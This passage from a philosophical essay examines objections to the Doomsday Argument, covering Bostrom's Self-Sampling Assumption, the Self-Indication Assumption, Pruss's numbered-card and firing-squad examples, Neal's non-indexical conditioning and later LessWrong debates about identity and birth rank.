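Bostrom considers the dilemma "somewhat more substantial" than Greenberg's other objections, and credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with a more detailed version of the idea. He replies that you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist, not from a larger set that includes merely possible ones. His reason, which resembles Leslie's point about birth, is that a merely possible person is never there to take himself as a sample. In the debate with Hanson, Bostrom had used the analogy of pointing at a stone. You would not treat the stone as a random sample of all possible stones and conclude that there are probably a great many stones.

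*Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* describes what would have to happen for possible people to count. A messenger would have to pick someone at random from all possible observers, travel to the physical world to see whether that observer existed, and report back. The messenger could find that the person did not exist, but you could never have discovered that you did not exist.

The difference this makes can be calculated with Greenberg's urn, where ten balls may be any ten of the hundred. Suppose the balls stand in a random line. You draw one at random from those that are there and find that it was third in line. The probability of this is 1/10 if there are ten balls and 1/100 if there are a hundred, so you have evidence for ten. It doesn't matter that this particular ball might have been missing, because you would have drawn some ball anyway. But suppose you choose the number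 57 in advance and then look for that ball. The probability that it is there and third in line is 1/100 whether there are ten balls or a hundred, so finding it third is no evidence either way.

Greenberg's in-the-pool condition therefore applies if someone names you in advance and then checks whether you exist, but not if you are a random draw from whoever exists. Nobody named you in advance, so Bostrom has a good answer to the dilemma as Greenberg states it.

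His argument does not show that you are like a random draw from everyone who exists. Merely possible people never consider their place in history, which is a reason to leave them out of the sample but not to give equal weight to everyone who remains, including people who will live thousands of years from now. Likewise, Greenberg's heavy balls really are in the urn, but you would be wrong to treat ball 3 as a random draw from all hundred.

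Bostrom says that to criticise the SSA effectively, a critic should show that it has unacceptable results in some cases, explain why the arguments for it fail, and ideally propose a better principle. He thinks Greenberg does none of these. This is a fair complaint about the review, which contains no rival rule for someone who really doesn't know her birth rank. But a critic can accept the SSA for that person and deny that it applies to people who have always known roughly when they were born.

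## The debate since 2002: whether the argument fails without a claim about identity

Greenberg made two separate complaints about the Doomsday Argument, that nobody has picked you at random from the whole of history and that perhaps you could not have been born at another time. Most later critics pursued only the first. They agree with the identity objector that your birth rank is no evidence of an early end to humanity, but they think this would hold even if you could have been anybody.

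### A sample without a sampling process

In 2002 George Sowers compared birth rank to a running count. Suppose you take balls one by one from an urn that holds either ten or a million. After counting seven, you have learned only that the urn holds at least seven, which is true in either case. Sowers thinks that we can likewise infer from a birth rank of 60 billion only that there will be at least 60 billion people. He sets its likelihood at 1 on both hypotheses, as the identity objection does, but his reason doesn't depend on which sperm and egg a person came from. He thinks a random draw requires all birth ranks to be equally probable whenever it takes place, but they come up in order, so only one is available at a time.

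Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, answers that the reasoning involves random sampling "only in a metaphorical sense". As in his reply to Greenberg, he treats the SSA as a rule about credences. He also points out that "my rank is 60 billion" is more informative than "there will be at least 60 billion people", since the second statement is also true for people with other ranks.

Bostrom then compares two versions of the Incubator. In the first, the machine creates everyone at once, in ten numbered cells or a hundred depending on a coin toss. In the second, it creates one person a day, and each dies before the next one appears. Nobody knows her cell number until noon. In the second version only one cell number is possible each day, which is Sowers's point about birth ranks. But a person who doesn't know what day it is can't use this fact, so Bostrom thinks her credences before noon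 should be the same in both versions.

That seems right, but Bostrom's treatment of the urn is less convincing. He says the evidence does favour ten balls if every count up to the urn's total is equally likely when the boss returns. A count of seven then has a probability of one in ten with ten balls and one in a million with a million. But there is no obvious reason why the time of the boss's return should depend on how many balls the urn holds. If you remove one ball a minute and he is equally likely to return after any number of minutes up to a million, the probability that he finds you at the seventh ball is one in a million for both urns.

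Bostrom objects that in a natural version of the story, the boss would be especially likely to find all ten balls out, so by analogy you should expect to be the last human ever born. The analogy fails there, because after the last human has died, nobody is left to ask about her rank. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), another reply to Sowers in *Mind*, concludes that his thought experiment is identical to an earlier one by Dieks, whose idea was that a longer human history gives you more chances to exist.

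In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober also asks for a sampling process. Leslie had anticipated the complaint that no deity pulled our souls from an urn, and answered that urns are useful for thinking about many ordinary matters. For example, if Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike none, although they drive equally often in the same city, we can ask how likely this would be if each accident were a draw from an urn with one ball for each man. Sober accepts the example because each driver has some tendency to cause accidents, but he argues that nothing has a tendency to give you a random place in human history.

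Bostrom's answer to Sowers works here too. The uncomputed digit of pi has no tendency to be a 7, yet 10% is still a sensible credence that it is. But Sober also proposes a test. He joined a coin collectors' association in childhood, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and the American Philosophical Association later. He argues that if Leslie's reasoning is sound, then among equally old organisations, those that people join earlier in life should tend to die out sooner. There is no sign of this, and no reason to expect it unless joining an organisation starts some process that later ends it.

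A defender of the Doomsday Argument can reject this prediction. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* works out what the SSA implies if you know that there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion, and then learn that you are early in your own. Most people live in the large civilisations, so at first yours is much more likely to be large. Being early in it favours a small one by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and leave only the ordinary evidence. Knowing how long other groups last therefore removes the doomsday shift. We know a good deal about how long clubs last, but we have no such knowledge about other intelligent species, so Sober's test does not apply to the case in dispute.

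### Numbered cards and a firing squad

*Doomsday, numbered cards and firing squads* (Pruss 2016) addresses the identity objection. It imagines a Demiurge, a maker of worlds, who tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one person, and on tails he creates a hundred, one every twenty years. You learn that you are the first. By the doomsday reasoning, being first has a probability of 1 on heads and 1/100 on tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 50% to about 99%, as in the Incubator.

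Pruss notes that "essentiality of origins" might be a problem, because perhaps you could not have been anywhere else in the order. He thinks there is some reason to regard this as irrelevant, since what matters is what may be true for all you know. But he changes the example rather than rely on that reply. The Demiurge now creates either one person or a hundred, each on a separate planet, and then deals them cards numbered from 1 upwards. You get card 1. Your origin did not determine your card, so nobody can object that you could not have had a different one. The likelihoods are still 1 and 1/100, and the answer is still 99%.

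Someone who finds 99% too high in this version must have a reason that doesn't involve birth order. Pruss finds one in a firing squad example. A hundred blindfolded people, including you, each face an expert marksman. If a coin lands heads, one marksman has a blank and the other ninety-nine have bullets; if it lands tails, they all have blanks. You survive, and before you can see who else survived, the dictator deals numbered cards to the survivors and you get card 1.

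Getting card 1 favours heads by a hundred to one. But you had only a 1/100 chance of surviving on heads, and you were certain to survive on tails. The probability that you survive and get card 1 is 1/100 × 1 on heads and 1 × 1/100 on tails, so your credence in heads should stay at 50%. If creation is like survival, the doomsday reasoning is mistaken because it counts the card as evidence but not the fact that you are there to receive it.

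The firing squad's victims all existed before the shots, so each of them could have died. Leslie denies that anyone comparable was waiting to be created, replying that only those who are born can find themselves as anything. Pruss says he doesn't know whether this difference between survival and creation matters, though his intuition is that your existence should count as evidence.

The identity objector reaches the same result as Pruss for a different reason. Pruss holds that your existence favours Many, your early rank favours Few, and these two large shifts cancel. The objector denies that either shift occurs, because on Kripke's view you had to come from a particular sperm and egg, and they were no more likely to meet on Many than on Few, since the early history is the same on both.

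### The Self-Indication Assumption

Pruss's intuition is a case of the SIA, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. In the standard example, the odds of Few to Many start at 1 to 19. Many has a thousand times as many people, so the SIA changes the odds to 1 to 19,000, and the probability of Few falls from 5% to about 0.005%. Your rank is a thousand times more likely if Few is true, so taking it into account cancels the first update and returns the probability of Few to 5%.

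*Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* traces this idea to a 1992 paper by Dieks and credits Kopf and colleagues with first showing, in 1994, that the two shifts cancel exactly. Their analogy is a pair of roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, the probability that it is on the short road is about 1%. If you then learn that it is the third house from the north end, the probability rises to 50%, because each road has one such house. You would also have said 50% if you had just been asked to choose between the roads.

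Kopf and colleagues say the Doomsday Argument is unnecessary if you start with the probability that a history of a certain length occurs, without assuming that you are in it. They do not claim to have proved the argument wrong. The road analogy is flawed because both roads exist, while Few and Many cannot both be true.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends the SIA by arguing that possible people should count in the same way as actual ones. In his example, God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Olum compares this with two experiments on volunteers from a very large pool:

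- In the random experiment, the experimenter tosses the coin and then picks ten or a thousand volunteers at random. If you find that she has picked you, your credence in tails should be 99%. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, it should go back to 50%.
- In the guaranteed experiment, she always includes you and gives you a random room. Being there tells you nothing, and learning that your room is one of the first ten should raise your credence in heads to 99%.

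Olum thinks our situation resembles the random experiment, because everyone in it can reason the same way. The experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, since only ten take part if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a thousand take part, and if they all believe they were guaranteed a place, at least 990 of them are wrong.

The identity objector has in mind a third experiment, in which the experimenter always puts you in one of the first ten rooms and, if the coin lands tails, fills the other 990 with people who would otherwise have stayed in the pool. Neither your presence nor your room number is then evidence about the coin. This conclusion matches Olum's for anyone who has seen her room number. Someone who hasn't can't use it, because she can't tell whether she is one of the ten who would have been there however the coin landed.

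The best-known case against the SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion, and the physical evidence favours neither. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because under the SIA the second theory is already a trillion times likelier. Birth rank does not cancel this shift, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* adds that the SIA would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if we initially gave that possibility any credence.

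Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories really were equally likely before we considered the number of observers. But he suggests that perhaps we should give a theory less initial credence the larger the universe it describes. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if he promises ten million, so your trust in him must fall as the promise grows.

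This second answer creates a problem for Olum. If Many also lost credence in proportion to its population, the loss would cancel its boost from the SIA, and the doomsday shift would return. Olum would need a reason to apply the discount to theories about the size of the universe but not to hypotheses about how long humanity will last.

More recent defences of the SIA point out that the SSA can be just as presumptuous. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a good example in his 2024 blog post *Reasoning about doom*, although he does not offer it in support of the SIA. He imagines a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will otherwise guarantee that humanity survives for millions of years. Nobody has been able to measure the digit, so your credence that it is even should presumably be 50%. But if the two outcomes are Few and Many, the SSA and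 your birth rank raise this to 99.9%, while under the SIA it stays at 50%. Both assumptions can therefore make you extremely confident about physics without an experiment, the SIA when you don't know your birth rank and the SSA when you do.

Schwarz also complains that the usual presentations leave out most of what we know. If a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect it to go on growing for a while, and the growth of the human population is evidence of the same kind. Leslie can include this evidence in his starting credences, so the complaint doesn't refute his version of the argument.

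### Conditioning on everything except "I"

The statistician Radford Neal thinks both the SSA and the SIA are unnecessary. His *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) proposes using everything you remember as evidence, including trivia such as your opinion of rice pudding, but leaving out the indexical fact that these memories are *yours*. Your evidence is then only that somebody exists with exactly these memories.

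The probability that a person with precisely your memories would exist, ε, was always extremely small. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, so such a person would have to be about the 60 billionth human. Whether there is one depends on the early part of history, which is the same on both Few and Many. The trillions of extra people on Many don't make it any likelier, because they will remember living later. So ε is the same on both hypotheses, and the probability of Few is 0.05ε ÷ (0.05ε + 0.95ε), which is 5%.

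Neal's argument is very close to the repaired identity objection, except that it uses memories instead of origins. The objector has to claim that you could not have been one of the later people, while Neal needs only the much safer claim that none of them will have your memories.

He tests the method on an ordinary case. You are a subject in an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that *some* subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would rise from 5% to 6.9%. But you were bound to get some sequence, so which one you got should make no difference. Your recruitment does make a large number of subjects more likely, and it raises the probability of 20 subjects from 5% to 9.5%.

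Neal's method also gives 9.5%, using a sufficiently detailed description in place of the word "I". Any particular subject is so unlikely to have all your characteristics that the probability of finding one who does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects.

Neal also suggests that the SSA without the SIA would require everyone to have a unique "essence" in addition to their memories, and somehow to know which essence is theirs. He considers such essences mystical and would rather do without them. Bostrom would deny that the SSA requires them, and Neal says only that it can "perhaps" be seen this way. But if Neal is right, it is the defender of the Doomsday Argument who depends on a doubtful view of identity.

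One of Neal's examples shows that the argument has little to do with time. In it, you live in a Himalayan village of about a hundred people, which visitors tell you is the highest in the world. From their reports, you think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under the SSA, being among the hundred highest people multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller figure by about a thousand, so your credence in it should rise from 50% to about 99.9%. It is hard to believe that you could learn this from your altitude. The village would exist whichever figure was right, just as the early humans exist on both Few and Many.

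Neal's method has its own drawbacks. If you don't know your position, it favours the larger universe almost as strongly as the Presumptuous Philosopher does, because more observers mean more chances that someone has your memories. It also stops working if the universe is big enough to contain every possible set of memories, because someone with yours is then certain to exist whichever theory is true. Neal estimates that this would take a universe vastly larger than the part we can observe, and he sets infinite universes aside for most of the paper.

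### The causal version on LessWrong

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong have revived the identity objection in causal terms. They argue that you exist because two particular people conceived a child at a particular time, and that those people exist because of similar events a generation earlier, and so on back through your ancestors. An early or late delivery could have moved your birth by a few weeks, but not by a thousand years. These writers say that anyone who supposes otherwise is imagining a soul that could have entered a different body. Their argument is essentially Parfit's claim about conception, and it doesn't depend on Kripke's stronger claim about what is necessary.

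*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a post that was online by early 2026, adds the objection that until humanity is extinct, nobody can draw a random person from all the humans who will ever live, so treating yourself as such a draw assumes information from the future. According to the post, you may still regard yourself as typical of the people born so far. But the Doomsday Argument only compares possible totals and doesn't assume that anyone knows the real one, though this doesn't show that it assigns the right likelihoods.

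One commenter on the post gives a particularly clear version of the identity objection, arguing that once we have said that all these people exist, including a very early one, it is no further coincidence that you are that person. Another commenter replies, without mentioning souls, that if every human who ever lives says "I am in the final 95% of humans to be born", 95% of them will be right. The commenter asks why you, as a human, shouldn't be 95% confident when you say it.

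This is a good reason for someone who has no idea when she lives. But if Few is true, everyone alive today is in the final 95%, and if Many is true, nobody is. So we are all right or all wrong together, like the three early recipients in the altered emerald experiment. The 95% success rate comes from counting people across all of history, but you know which part of history you are in.

*The Meta-Anthropic Argument* also prompted an exchange about a shop that gives its customers numbered tickets. You take ticket 20 and have no idea when the shop closes. Should you conclude that it will close soon, because otherwise your number would be unusually low? One commenter says you sometimes should. If half the shops in a town close every evening and restart their numbering, while the other half never close, then drawing ticket 20 from a randomly chosen shop is evidence that the shop is one that closes.

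That is correct, but it relies on a known mixture of shops and on a customer who could have come at another time. The post's author replied that ordinary customers were alive when the shop opened and chose when to visit. If every customer were ten minutes old, they could infer nothing about closing time from a low ticket number. The first commenter wasn't satisfied and asked why it should matter *which* unknown causes had brought the customers in.

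A further reply on the forum removes the knowledge on which the causal version depends. Imagine people who spend their first years sealed in eggs. They know nothing about their parents or the date, and hear only news reports about the problem they have to solve, such as whether Few or Many is true. They can't argue that their parents lived early, because for all they know their parents lived late. This is Bostrom's amnesia case without the forgetting. One answer is that they should decline to give a probability, or divide their credence between the rival rules.

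If they choose a rule, it determines what they believe when they hatch and learn their birth ranks. With the usual starting credences, a person who followed the SSA in the egg will then be 98% confident in Few, and one who also accepted the SIA will be 5% confident. Learning who their parents were will not settle the disagreement.
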